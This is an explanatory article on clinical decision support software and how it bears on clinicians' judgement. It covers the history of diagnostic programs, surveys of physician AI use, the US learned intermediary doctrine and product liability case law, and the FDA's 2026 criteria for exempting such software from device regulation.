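# How clinical decision support affects clinicians' autonomy, competence and role as learned intermediaries

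## What clinical decision support is and how it enters a clinician's decision

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient's prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The term covers a pop-up warning about two drugs that interact, a score for a patient's risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and a chatbot that proposes diagnoses for a case a doctor types in. Clinicians now commonly receive CDS through the electronic medical record (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020, *An overview of clinical decision support systems*), though some products run separately from it.

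Patients often receive medical information through a doctor, nurse or pharmacist, who reads it first, judges how it applies to the patient and passes on what matters. US law treats a prescriber in this position as a learned intermediary, the person whom a drug's maker must warn. Clinical decision support (CDS) changes this role because it can both supply facts that a busy clinician would have forgotten and take over part of the judgment.

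*The Impact of eHealth on the Quality and Safety of Health Care*, a systematic overview, divides clinical decision support software into patient-specific inputs, a knowledge base, the logic that applies one to the other, and outputs. In a drug-interaction checker, the knowledge base is a list of risky pairs and the logic is little more than a lookup. In a machine-learning product, the knowledge and logic are combined in a statistical model that developers have fitted to past cases. Systems also vary in how much they do for the clinician. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* lists alerting, interpreting, critiquing, assisting, diagnosing and managing.

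### The main kinds

| Kind | What goes in | What comes out | When the clinician sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and drug alerts | The new order, current medicines, allergies, age, test results | A warning, or a prompt about an overdue test or vaccine | On opening the chart or signing the order |
| Order sets and defaults | A diagnosis or planned procedure, plus the hospital's protocol | A bundle of orders with drug, dose and duration pre-set | While composing the order |
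| Risk scores | Vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, age | A number or category for the chance of an event such as sepsis | In the chart at any time, or as an alert above a threshold |
| Computer-aided detection | An X-ray, a scan or live endoscopy video | Marks on suspicious areas, sometimes with a probability | Before, during or after the clinician's own reading |
| Language models consulted in free text | A typed question and whatever part of the case the clinician includes | A written answer, often with references | After asking |

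The types of support in the table differ in what happens when the clinician does nothing. An order set with a preset seven-day course produces a seven-day course unless someone edits it. An alert may hold the order until the clinician responds, or it may appear without requiring a response; *The Impact of eHealth* calls these prompts active and passive. A risk score has no effect unless someone looks at it or the hospital has connected it to an alert. A language model gives no advice until a clinician types a question, and the wording of the question determines how much of the patient's case the model receives.

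The timing of decision support matters most with images. A radiologist who has already searched a scan can use the software's marks as a second look. If the marks are there from the start, the radiologist begins the search from them and is more prone to automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's suggestion more weight than the evidence warrants.

Real products mix these kinds. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a 2026 review of diagnostic error, describes a heart disease program that combined hospital records, test results and electrocardiograms with guidelines and risk models to recommend tests or treatments as clinicians entered orders. *The Value of Clinical Decision Support in Healthcare* reviews examples of risk algorithms for illnesses as varied as sepsis, brain injury, coronary artery disease, chronic kidney disease and several cancers. Products also differ in legal status, because US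 law excludes some CDS from its definition of a medical device, as the Food and Drug Administration explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

### One prescription, step by step

Mrs. Hale, an invented patient, is 74. Her medication list includes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, for an irregular heartbeat. She comes to a clinic with a urinary infection, and Dr. Osei chooses trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding.

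By the time Osei opens the order screen, three judgements have already been made: that Mrs. Hale's symptoms mean infection, that the infection needs an antibiotic, and which antibiotic to use. The screen then fills in a dose and a three-day course. Osei can check both against Mrs. Hale's kidney function or leave them unchanged.

When Osei signs, the software compares the new drug with the medication list, finds the pair on its list of known interactions and displays an alert. Osei has no say in this step. Other people put the pair on the list and gave it a severity level. *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability*, a 2012 legal analysis by Ridgely and Greenberg, describes how lawyers for software vendors warned their clients that a missing interaction could lead to a lawsuit. Vendors responded with contracts that kept hospitals from changing the severity levels and with lists that include far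 too many interactions, so how often an alert interrupts Osei depends partly on a vendor's fear of being sued.

The prescriber has the most room for judgement when she reads the alert, but this is also the easiest step to skip. The alert names the two drugs and the danger, but it may not include what she needs to weigh that danger, such as how stable Mrs. Hale's clotting tests have been or whether another antibiotic would do. Prescribers also learn from experience to expect little from alerts. Ridgely and Greenberg cite a 2007 literature review in which one study found that 11% of prescribing orders set off an alert and that clinicians went ahead with 88% of those orders. In another study, clinicians who gave their opinion at the moment of the alert rated only one in nine as helpful. These figures are old and come from particular systems, so they are poor guides to any hospital's rate today,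 but they explain why a prescriber might click through an alert before reading it.

Osei now accepts the advice or overrides it, that is, dismisses or departs from it. She could cancel the order and prescribe a different antibiotic. She could keep it, lower the warfarin dose and arrange a blood test within days. Or suppose Mrs. Hale mentions that her cardiologist stopped the warfarin last month. The list is out of date, the alert is false, and the override is correct. (Had the hospital made this alert a hard stop, the order would stay blocked until Osei met some set condition.)

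An override by itself is therefore weak evidence of anything. *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (Miller, 2002) summarises a 1999 randomised trial by Bates and colleagues, in which clinicians at a large teaching hospital saw a reminder whenever they ordered a laboratory test that appeared redundant. They cancelled 300 of the 437 tests and overrode the reminder for the other 137. When the researchers checked the charts, 41% of the overrides looked justified. Clinicians thus went ahead with 31% of the tests, far below the 88% of drug orders that went ahead, and their overrides included some sound decisions and, apparently, more poor ones.

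Finally, the software stores the alert and Osei's response. Ridgely and Greenberg stress that this audit trail remains even when the physician had good reason to stop paying attention. If Osei only clicks past the alert, the record looks the same whether she questioned Mrs. Hale carefully or never read the alert. The record shows her judgement only if she writes down her reason. If she also removes the warfarin from the list, the next prescriber won't get the same false alarm.

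### From records to advice: the learning health system

Mrs. Hale's record can later affect the care of other patients. A learning health system is a health organisation that routinely turns records of its own care into evidence and uses that evidence to guide its practice. The idea predates most of the software. In 1988 the informatics researcher McDonald listed the expected benefits of electronic records, and *Personalizing Drug Selection Using Advanced Clinical Decision Support* quotes the third, "systematic analysis of past clinical experience to guide future practices and policies".

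Clinicians treat patients and record what they did and what happened. Analysts pool the records and look for a pattern, for example by comparing how often patients on warfarin bled after taking each of several antibiotics. If the pattern holds up, the hospital changes its advice by raising the severity of one alert, removing another, or making a safer antibiotic the default. Clinicians then prescribe under the new advice, and analysts repeat the process with the new records.

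Clinical decision support (CDS) is the usual way that evidence from patient records gets back to the bedside, and it also affects what those records contain. Once a default steers most patients to one antibiotic, the records hold fewer cases of the alternatives to compare it with. When clinicians override an alert, analysts can learn from a written reason that the alert misfired, but without one they have to guess. Clinicians in such a system supply evidence as well as receive it, often without realising it.

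### From the "Greek Oracle" to the chatbot

Miller's timeline of diagnostic programs starts in the 1950s, although Sutton and colleagues date the first use of CDS to the 1980s. The timeline includes a 1961 program that used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to diagnose congenital heart disease. The most ambitious early program was INTERNIST-1, which the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople began at the University of Pittsburgh in the early 1970s. Randolph Miller joined them as a medical student. The program, which Miller, Pople and Myers describe in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, was designed to cover all of internal medicine, while others were limited to a small specialty.

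It had a profile of findings for each disease, with two numbers for each finding. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measured how strongly the finding pointed to the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever had an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4, because most patients with the disease have a fever, but so do too many other people for it to suggest the diagnosis. Myers included a finding in a profile only if two separate groups had reliably reported it in the medical literature, whereas a learning health system draws on local records.

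Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls that one case typically took 60 to 90 minutes on INTERNIST-1. The physician described the patient using a vocabulary of about 5,000 findings, typed those findings in and watched the program work. The vocabulary could not fully express the order in which symptoms had appeared, so some of what the physician knew was lost.

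Miller and Masarie, who had helped build the program's successor, criticized this design in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), arguing that an over-ambitious model of decision support had helped keep diagnostic programs out of general use. Shortliffe's *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* explains the criticism most clearly. Under the oracle model, a physician turned to the program for advice, answered its questions and otherwise deferred to it. This wasted the physician's skill in observing patients and gave the physician too little control over which part of the program's knowledge to apply to the case. Miller's later history adds that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard, so few need a machine to do the entire job.

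Their replacement, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), was a set of tools on a desktop computer. A physician could enter a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, and quickly get a ranked list of 135 possibilities with an infection of the heart valves at the top. Another tool took the physician's own diagnosis and listed the findings that the diagnosis explained and those that were missing. Miller also concluded that evaluators should measure the physician and the program together, not the program alone. Miller and Masarie's paper is a two-page statement of belief from two developers of QMR, of whom only Miller had also helped build INTERNIST-1. It didn't test one design against the other, but its description of how software can push a clinician into a passive role still applies.

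Meanwhile, simpler software was producing experimental results. In a 1976 crossover trial that Miller summarises, McDonald gave nine physicians computer suggestions drawn from 390 protocols about conditions that drugs treat or cause. The physicians responded to 51% of 327 events when they had the suggestions and to 22% of 385 events when they did not. McDonald attributed many of the errors to human limits in processing data, which more training would not fix. A follow-up in 1980 added references to the reminders and kept reprints of the cited articles nearby. This did not significantly raise the response rate or prompt the physicians to read the articles.

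Advice then moved into the software that clinicians used to place orders. By 2002, Vanderbilt University's hospital used such a system for 625 of its 650 beds and more than 12,000 orders a day. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered US providers federal payments for using certified electronic records that included CDS, and interruptive alerts spread with the records. Clinicians could in principle read the interaction lists and reminder protocols that people had written for these systems, but later machine-learning models, fitted to thousands of records or images, have no such list of rules to read. Language models have since brought back the consultation, and the clinician chooses the question, much as Miller and Masarie wanted. But the answer comes as finished prose, and a clinician who accepts all of it without question is in much the same position as the user of INTERNIST-1.

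### How many clinicians use AI tools

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 and found that 72% had brought at least one use of AI into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023 (*2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 2026). The headline figure of 81%, which O'Reilly (2026) reports in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Much of this use is for paperwork. Among uses closer to CDS, 39% of physicians used AI to summarise research and standards of care (13% in 2024), and 17% used it to assist diagnosis (12% in 2024).

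Daily use is also common now, though the figures come from companies with products to sell. In a survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, more than half of physicians reported using AI every day (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). The publisher Wolters Kluwer puts daily use of generative AI at 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses in 2026 (*Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*).

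Usage logs avoid the weaknesses of self-report. An October 2026 study in *JAMA* examined OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions, with 13.9% on diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) adds that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and that the data cover use but not whether the answers were right or care improved. It also reports that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, where they are least equipped to spot a bad answer. Such questions ranged from 35% of the total in the specialty with the lowest share to 88% in emergency medicine, which had the highest. Relative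 to their numbers, physicians within ten years of graduation used the platform most.

Many people now influence a prescription like Mrs. Hale's, including some who never meet her. Who makes the decision when a vendor's list, a hospital's default and a physician's click all shape the same order? Will clinicians remain able to decide if they consult software from their first years in practice? And who is responsible for the result when the advice was wrong, or when it was right and the clinician dismissed it?

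## The learned intermediary rule and the assumptions behind it

US product liability law ordinarily requires a company that sells goods to warn foreseeable users of their dangers. The learned intermediary rule makes an exception for prescription drugs and devices. The manufacturer meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the prescriber, and it need not warn the patient. The patient can still sue if the warning to the prescriber was inadequate.

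### Where the rule came from

A New York trial court reached much the same result in 1948, in a case about the risk of overdose from a suppository. The rule has rested from the start on a belief about how doctors behave. The judge, quoted in FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine*, saw no reason to believe that a physician would set aside his own knowledge of drugs and "substitute for his own judgment that of a drug manufacturer".

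The phrase "learned intermediary" comes from the Eighth Circuit's *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1967, though courts usually cite it as 1966), which the manufacturer lost. Chloroquine, which destroys part of the retina in a small share of patients, permanently damaged Maxine Cornish's sight after she took it every day for about four years. Sterling Drug argued that it had no duty to warn about so rare a reaction. The precedents it relied on concerned goods sold over the counter, where warning people with an allergy does little good because most of them don't know they have it. The court replied that prescription drugs were different because the buyer's doctor was "a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer". A doctor who knew which symptoms to look for had an excellent chance of preventing an injury that came on slowly, so the doctor's skill was a reason to make the company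 warn.

In 1960 Sterling had added the risk to a product card that its sales representatives gave to doctors, but the jury could have found that doctors did not regularly consult such cards. The company wrote to every doctor in January 1963, the month after Cornish stopped taking the drug. It also blamed her doctors for failing to keep up with the medical literature, but the court rejected this defence. If Sterling had not made reasonable efforts to warn, it was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done".

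The reasons courts now repeat for the rule come largely from *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). In that case, Judge John Minor Wisdom described the prescriber's choice as "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". Other courts have added that a manufacturer's long list of side effects might frighten patients away from treatment they need, or contradict what their doctor has told them.

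The Washington Supreme Court observed in 2022 that every state had adopted the rule in some form, a remark that the law firm Reed Smith quotes in a state-by-state survey. The lawyer James Beck, writing as Bexis, counts 37 states whose highest court or legislature has adopted the rule. Both write for defence lawyers. Readers can check the counts against the decisions, but Reed Smith and Beck choose and praise their quotations as advocates. Reed Smith's survey also shows the rule spreading beyond drugs. Courts in several states apply it to pharmacists, and in 2024 the California Supreme Court explicitly applied it to medical devices, in a case about an electroconvulsive therapy machine.

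### When the maker must warn the patient

In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy man of 39, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within a month he had symptoms of polio, which left him paralysed from the waist down. The town had no doctor, so a pharmacist ran the clinic. The manufacturer had told the local medical society about the risk and had included a warning with each 100-dose bottle, but the pharmacist did not read it. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the Ninth Circuit majority held that these warnings were not enough, because no physician had weighed the risk for each person. The manufacturer had to make sure the warning reached the people who took the vaccine.

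Davis had a real choice to make, because the Surgeon General put the vaccine's risk below one case per million doses and an adult's chance of catching polio naturally that year was also only about 0.9 in a million. The medical society had decided that the campaign should go ahead, but the court refused to accept that collective decision as a substitute for a judgement about Davis. One judge dissented because the company had informed the society, which was in charge of the campaign. By analogy, a hospital that switches on software for every patient has also made a collective decision, and someone must still judge the software's advice for each patient.

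The classic defence of the rule comes from *Reyes*, a case in which the rule did not protect the manufacturer, Wyeth. A public health nurse gave Anita Reyes, a child, the company's polio vaccine at a Texas clinic, and she contracted polio. Wyeth said it had not known that the clinic would dispense the vaccine without a doctor's judgement. But its own expert witness testified that most people received the vaccine in mass programmes or county clinics, and the court judged the company by what it had reason to know. Software vendors may have better evidence of how clinicians use their products, because many systems log every response to an alert.

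Some courts have made exceptions to the rule for contraceptive pills and intrauterine devices, reasoning that the patient largely chooses the method and seldom sees the doctor. Most courts have refused to exempt the pill. More generally, under section 6(d) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, the maker must warn the patient when it has reason to know that clinicians will not be in a position to reduce the risk.

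The Supreme Court of New Jersey went further in *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999). The case concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that a doctor implants in the arm. The plaintiffs alleged that Wyeth had advertised it in women's magazines and on television without mentioning pain and scarring on removal. The court held, by five votes to two, that a company that markets a drug directly to consumers must warn them too. The majority wrote that the traditional reasons for the rule no longer applied, because patients now took part in the decision, doctors had little time to explain risks, and a company able to buy television advertising could hardly claim it had no way to reach patients. In the majority's view, only the complexity of the information might still support the old rule.

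The ruling had less practical effect than its reasoning suggests. A company that follows the FDA's rules on advertising and labelling is presumed to have warned adequately, and the court called compliance "virtually dispositive" unless the company had concealed something. The dissenters thought the state legislature had already settled the matter by adopting the learned intermediary rule in a statute. A federal appeals court applying Texas law kept the rule in a case about the same product. Eight years later, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007) could still name only New Jersey's court as having made the advertising exception.

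### The legal rule and the wider idea

People who discuss clinical software often use "learned intermediary" for the clinician's whole role between medical information and the patient, which is broader than a defence to a lawsuit. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, distinguish the legal rule from this broader role. The rule determines whom the manufacturer must warn, while malpractice and informed consent law cover the clinician's duty to inform and treat the patient properly.

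A manufacturer can therefore satisfy the rule even when the clinician does the job badly. If a drug company sends an adequate warning and the doctor never opens it, the company has met its duty to warn, though no one has interpreted the warning for the patient. The rule covers only claims about warnings, so a patient can still sue over a badly made or badly designed product. *Beyond Automation* (2026) treats the doctrine as a useful analogy for AI, but a weaker one when a clinician cannot verify how a system behaves.

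### Four premises and three kinds of software

Stated as an argument, the wider idea needs four premises:

1. The clinician understands the product.
2. The clinician receives adequate information about it.
3. The clinician judges it for this particular patient.
4. The clinician can pass on what matters to the patient.

If all four are true, informing the clinician protects the patient at least as well as informing the patient directly. Suppose Dr. Osei, still treating Mrs. Hale's urinary infection, can use three products: a dose calculator that shows its formula, a sepsis score whose vendor keeps the formula secret, and a language model.

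The calculator uses the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates how fast the kidneys clear a drug from the blood:

clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × serum creatinine in mg/dL), multiplied by 0.85 for a woman

Mrs. Hale is 74, weighs 45 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4, so her creatinine clearance is about 25. The antibiotic's labeled dose for a clearance between 15 and 30 is half the usual dose. Osei can redo the calculation by hand. If a nurse had entered the weight in pounds, 99 instead of 45, the calculator would have returned a clearance of 55 and the full dose. Osei could find that mistake by checking the inputs.

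Osei understands the sepsis score less well. She knows it draws on vital signs and laboratory results, but not how much weight each one carries. The first premise may still hold. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown how often those drugs help and whom they harm. Osei could understand the score in the same way if she knew how often it was wrong in patients like Mrs. Hale.

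Vendors often withhold that kind of information. Evans and Pasquale, in *Product Liability Suits for FDA-Regulated AI/ML Software*, report that developers strongly resist sharing their training data and at most offer summaries, such as the number of patients and their conditions. Some contracts for electronic records also contain gag clauses that keep users from publicising safety problems, whereas a drug's label has to list its known dangers.

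Even with full disclosure, the language model's developer can tell Osei that answers depend on wording and are sometimes false, but it can't list the false ones in advance. For example, Osei might ask whether trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole suits a 74-year-old woman with a urinary infection and get a reassuring answer. If she adds that the woman takes warfarin, the answer may be a warning about bleeding.

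*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) goes further. It argues that the learned intermediary rule presumes the clinician is well placed to check the product, but that the developer is better placed than a busy clinician to detect when such a model invents convincing evidence. This is right about patterns of error, since a developer can test thousands of answers. The argument is less convincing for a single answer, because the developer may never see the exchange, while Osei knows Mrs. Hale and can open the cited article, though this helps only if she has time to check.

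The third premise requires a judgement about this patient. With the calculator, Osei can see that the formula leaves out things such as a sudden fall in kidney function, and she can allow for them herself. But suppose the secret score is high and she also notices that Mrs. Hale's pulse is fast. She cannot tell whether the score already includes the pulse, so she risks either counting it twice or ignoring a useful sign.

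A clinician using the language model begins to exercise judgement when she writes her question, and she can reword it and ask again. If the answers conflict, she knows to check before relying on either, though she may not ask a second time if her waiting room is full.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (2021) rejects the third premise for much of medical AI. It calls the claim that such systems are only ever advisory a "legal fiction", because clinicians are unlikely to notice most of a system's errors, especially when their employer has told them that it performs better than they do. This is a prediction about behaviour, and how plausible it is depends on the product. Clinicians can catch the pounds-for-kilograms mistake far more easily than a bad weighting in a score whose formula is secret.

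How well Osei can tell Mrs. Hale what matters depends on the software she is using. She can explain that she is halving the dose because Mrs. Hale's kidneys clear the drug slowly. She can report that the sepsis score shows a high risk, but not which facts made it high. She can pass on the language model's clear explanation, but it will lack the warning about bleeding if she forgot to include the warfarin in her prompt. Clinicians were already failing to pass on important information before any of this software existed. The New Jersey court cited a 1997 FDA survey of 1,000 patients in which only a third had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects of the drugs they were taking.

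These differences don't depend on whether a product counts as AI. If a vendor published its sepsis score's weights and error rates, the score would be much more like the calculator.

### How the idea reached software

Regulators took up a version of the idea in the late 1980s, when few clinicians used such programs. In draft policies of 1987 and 1989, the FDA proposed to exempt software from active regulation if "competent human intervention" would occur before any effect on a patient's health, meaning that someone could use clinical judgement to check the output. The diagnostic programs of the time fitted this description well, since a physician working through a case on INTERNIST-1 had ample opportunity to question its conclusion. The agency never finalized the policy and withdrew it in 2005.

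The debate resumed when Congress, in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 (FDASIA), asked for a strategy for regulating health software. In 2014 the FDA and two other agencies proposed a strategy under which the FDA would not focus its oversight on most CDS, and they held a public workshop. Hyman's *CDS and the "Learned Intermediary"* describes one criterion under discussion, that CDS advising a learned intermediary might need little regulation because the doctor still makes the final decision. In 2016 Congress wrote a related test into the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes some software from FDA regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice.

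Vendors write the same idea into their contracts. Evans and Pasquale find that developers commonly use licence terms to shift liability to the clinicians and hospitals that use their products. In the opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor*, Silvertooth (2026), a physician, describes clicking "I agree" on a software update without reading the terms that determine who is liable.

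The learned intermediary rule protects a drug company only if the company adequately warns the prescriber, and Sterling Drug lost because a jury found that it had not. For software, the regulatory proposals and the contracts rely instead on the clinician's mere presence. A vendor can name the clinician as the final decision-maker in its licence while telling her very little about when its product fails.

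### Hyman's doubts

Hyman, an emeritus professor of biomedical engineering at Texas A&M University, points out that the learned intermediary is a concept from liability law, not science or medicine. He doubts that the label fits every user of CDS. A clinician may be unable to reproduce a complex calculation that the software performed, or may have no time to reach an independent decision. He also asks how learned a user must be to use a given product safely, and who would establish that.

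Hyman also questions whether the design of the screen influences clinicians' decisions. He proposes a trial in which several CDS products give clinicians identical advice about an invented patient whose full record is available. The products differ only in how they present the advice, such as the order of a list, the wording, or the use of graphs or highlighting. If clinicians' decisions vary with the design, Hyman concludes, they are not acting independently of the software, the learned intermediary concept no longer holds, and regulators have a reason to examine the design before the product goes on sale.

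This sets a very high standard for independence. Presentation also affected doctors in *Cornish*, where they could easily miss a revised product card but were less likely to overlook a letter addressed to each of them. The court let the jury consider whether the company had warned doctors effectively, without concluding that doctors were incapable of judgement. A clinician who notices a dangerous interaction because the layout is clear may be exercising better judgement than one who misses it in a dense list. Hyman's trial would therefore be most useful if it also recorded which decisions were correct, and he does suggest that regulators ask for evidence that a design leads to good decisions. His proposal has a clear advantage over the policies he was criticising because it can be tested by experiment.

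### The case for and against suing the software's maker

Patients who sue over a service generally have to prove negligence, or a lack of reasonable care. Patients who sue over a defective product may be able to rely on strict liability, which can hold the seller responsible even if it was careful. Courts have hesitated to treat software as a product because it is intangible and often resembles a service. Evans and Pasquale argue that courts should treat software as a product if the FDA regulates it. Congress lets the FDA regulate medical products but not the practice of medicine, so a state court that called FDA-regulated software a service would imply that the agency had exceeded its powers.

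They give three reasons for wanting such suits. The FDA is short of money and expertise. Licence terms can steer negligence claims away from developers and towards clinicians, but a contract between a developer and a hospital cannot waive a patient's right to sue over a defective product. Without such suits, some injured patients might also have no remedy. For example, if a product outperforms unaided doctors on average but fails for a group that was scarce in its training data, a negligence claim may not succeed because using the product met the usual standard of care.

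In the first of two kinds of suit that follow, the patient claims a manufacturing defect, meaning that the product departs from its intended design. A developer that avoided FDA regulation by saying it intended clinicians to be able to review the software's reasoning has stated that this ability is part of the design. The patient's lawyer could then ask the physician on the witness stand how the software reached its advice. Evans and Pasquale argue that if the physician could not explain, the patient would have proved the defect.

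The test is ingenious, but its result depends on the physician as well as the software. A physician who never opened the explanation would fail however good it was, and one who read a plausible but false explanation could pass. A court would probably need to know what a reasonably careful physician could have learned from the product.

The second suit claims that the design was defective because the developer trained the software on too little data, or on data that were inaccurate or unlike the patients it would serve. Most courts would ask whether a reasonable alternative design existed. Better data are nearly always imaginable, so the parties would dispute whether the developer could have obtained them at an acceptable cost and without too much delay.

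The main objection is that liability could discourage innovation and slow the spread of software that helps most patients. Evans and Pasquale accept that courts should weigh this risk, but they think some delay is justified if the software injures people or entrenches unequal care. Another objection is that courts are reluctant to hold anyone strictly liable for information. A federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable for dangerous misinformation in a book. Another case found an aircraft landing chart defective, but lawyers regard it as an anomaly. Evans and Pasquale answer that training data are part of the software's design, not a publication that people read. This argument works better for a sepsis score than for a language model, because clinicians read a language model's output much as they would read a textbook.

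### What courts have decided about software

Courts have settled that the learned intermediary rule can cover machines as well as drugs, but not how it applies to software that advises the clinician. Etkin and Joralemon, writing in June 2026, say only that the rule "may still shield" the developer when a physician stands between the software and the patient. They note that some scholars doubt whether a physician can act as intermediary for a system whose reasoning she cannot see. *AI Enters the Exam Room*, an article by the defence lawyer Lanphear from the same spring, also treats how tort law will respond as an open question.

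In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a case lawyers cite about software for preventing heart disease, the court relied on a licence that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans, rather than on the learned intermediary rule. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* presents the ruling as an example of a contract that helped defend against liability. The ruling does not establish that a warning to the clinician would have been enough without the contract.

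The rule also fits advisory software awkwardly. A patient takes a drug, but a clinician uses CDS, so the ordinary duty to warn users would already require the vendor to warn the clinician. The rule would matter most when a patient claimed that the vendor should have warned her too. If a court classified CDS as a medical product, the patient could bring a strict liability claim, but the vendor could argue that it had to warn only the clinician. That argument would not answer a claim of defective design. The patient could also reply, citing *Davis* and section 6(d), that the vendor knew clinicians were accepting the advice without judging it.

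She would also have to prove that a better warning would have changed what the clinician did. This requirement defeats many claims about drugs. Hollingsworth LLP's *Non-Prescribing Treating Physicians and Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for Eli Lilly against a man who had suffered a stroke, because he had not shown that causal link. The proof could be even harder with software, because a clinician who clicks through every screen might have clicked through the warning too. That would help the vendor on causation but undermine its claim that a learned intermediary had judged the advice.

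## Independent review as the legal line between advice and a medical device

The 21st Century Cures Act makes independent review one of the tests for whether CDS is legally a medical device. The makers of many devices must show the FDA evidence before selling them, but a hospital can start using software that falls outside the definition without the agency having examined it.

### The four criteria

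Software escapes device regulation under this provision only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
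3. Its purpose is to support a health care professional, or give that professional recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the developer does not intend the professional to "rely primarily" on them when deciding about an individual patient.

On 6 January 2026, the FDA issued guidance on how it interprets these criteria, and it reissued the guidance with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, but a developer that departs from it risks a dispute with the agency.

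The criteria on images and on medical information concern the software's inputs. A potassium result in Mrs. Hale's record counts as medical information, but software that converts an analyser's electrical response into that result is processing a signal, so it is a device. A single glucose result is information, while a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan is a device, no matter how well its output is explained.

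The exemption covers only recommendations made to professionals, so software that advises patients directly remains a device. The FDA's examples of acceptable support include order sets, reminders, and warnings about duplicate tests and drug interactions. Dr. Osei's warfarin alert is therefore not a device, provided she can review its basis, whereas an alarm that detects sepsis is a device.

### What the developer should disclose

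The FDA recommends that developers seeking to meet the independent-review criterion state the product's purpose, intended users and intended patients. They should also identify the medical information the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain it and how good the data must be. They should describe the algorithm's general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the patients in the data resemble their own. The software's output should include relevant facts about the individual patient and flag any missing or corrupted input.

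Developers may put everything except those patient-specific facts in the labelling instead of on the screen, so they can follow much of this advice in a document that Osei never opens. The FDA wants the background in plain language even when the algorithm is proprietary. It also asks developers to avoid overloading clinicians and to put the most useful information first.

Two of the FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. Both programs use a patient's diagnosis and demographics to search a database of clinical studies, and then rank approved treatments. The FDA does not classify the cancer program as a device, because the program gives the clinician the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full reports or show which studies matched best, although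 nothing in the example suggests that its rankings are worse.

### Urgent decisions

No amount of disclosure is enough if the software supports a critical, time-sensitive decision, because the FDA reasons that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to "over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system". This can lead them to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because no prompt appeared (an error of omission). The FDA says urgency makes the bias worse because the user cannot adequately consider other information. It cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings for the concept.

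Here the FDA does consider how clinicians are likely to behave, but it judges the time available by the medical task alone, regardless of Osei's full waiting room. Even if she dismisses a drug alert in two seconds, the alert is not time-critical on this reading, because a urinary infection does not require a decision that fast.

### What changed from 2022

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter about software that gave a single answer. The agency held that giving a specific diagnosis, a specific treatment or a risk score for a particular disease went beyond supporting a clinician, so software that did this was a device even if its reasoning was easy to follow. The agency also warned that automation bias might be more likely when a program offered one solution instead of a list.

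In 2026 the FDA kept the rule that a specific output fails the criterion on recommendations, but it dropped that warning and announced an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse the policy without a new law.

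The agency also moved urgency from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review; the correction of 29 January removed a leftover reference. It relaxed its view of medical information as well. In 2022, this had to be the kind of information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Other information can now qualify if well-accepted sources support its relevance.

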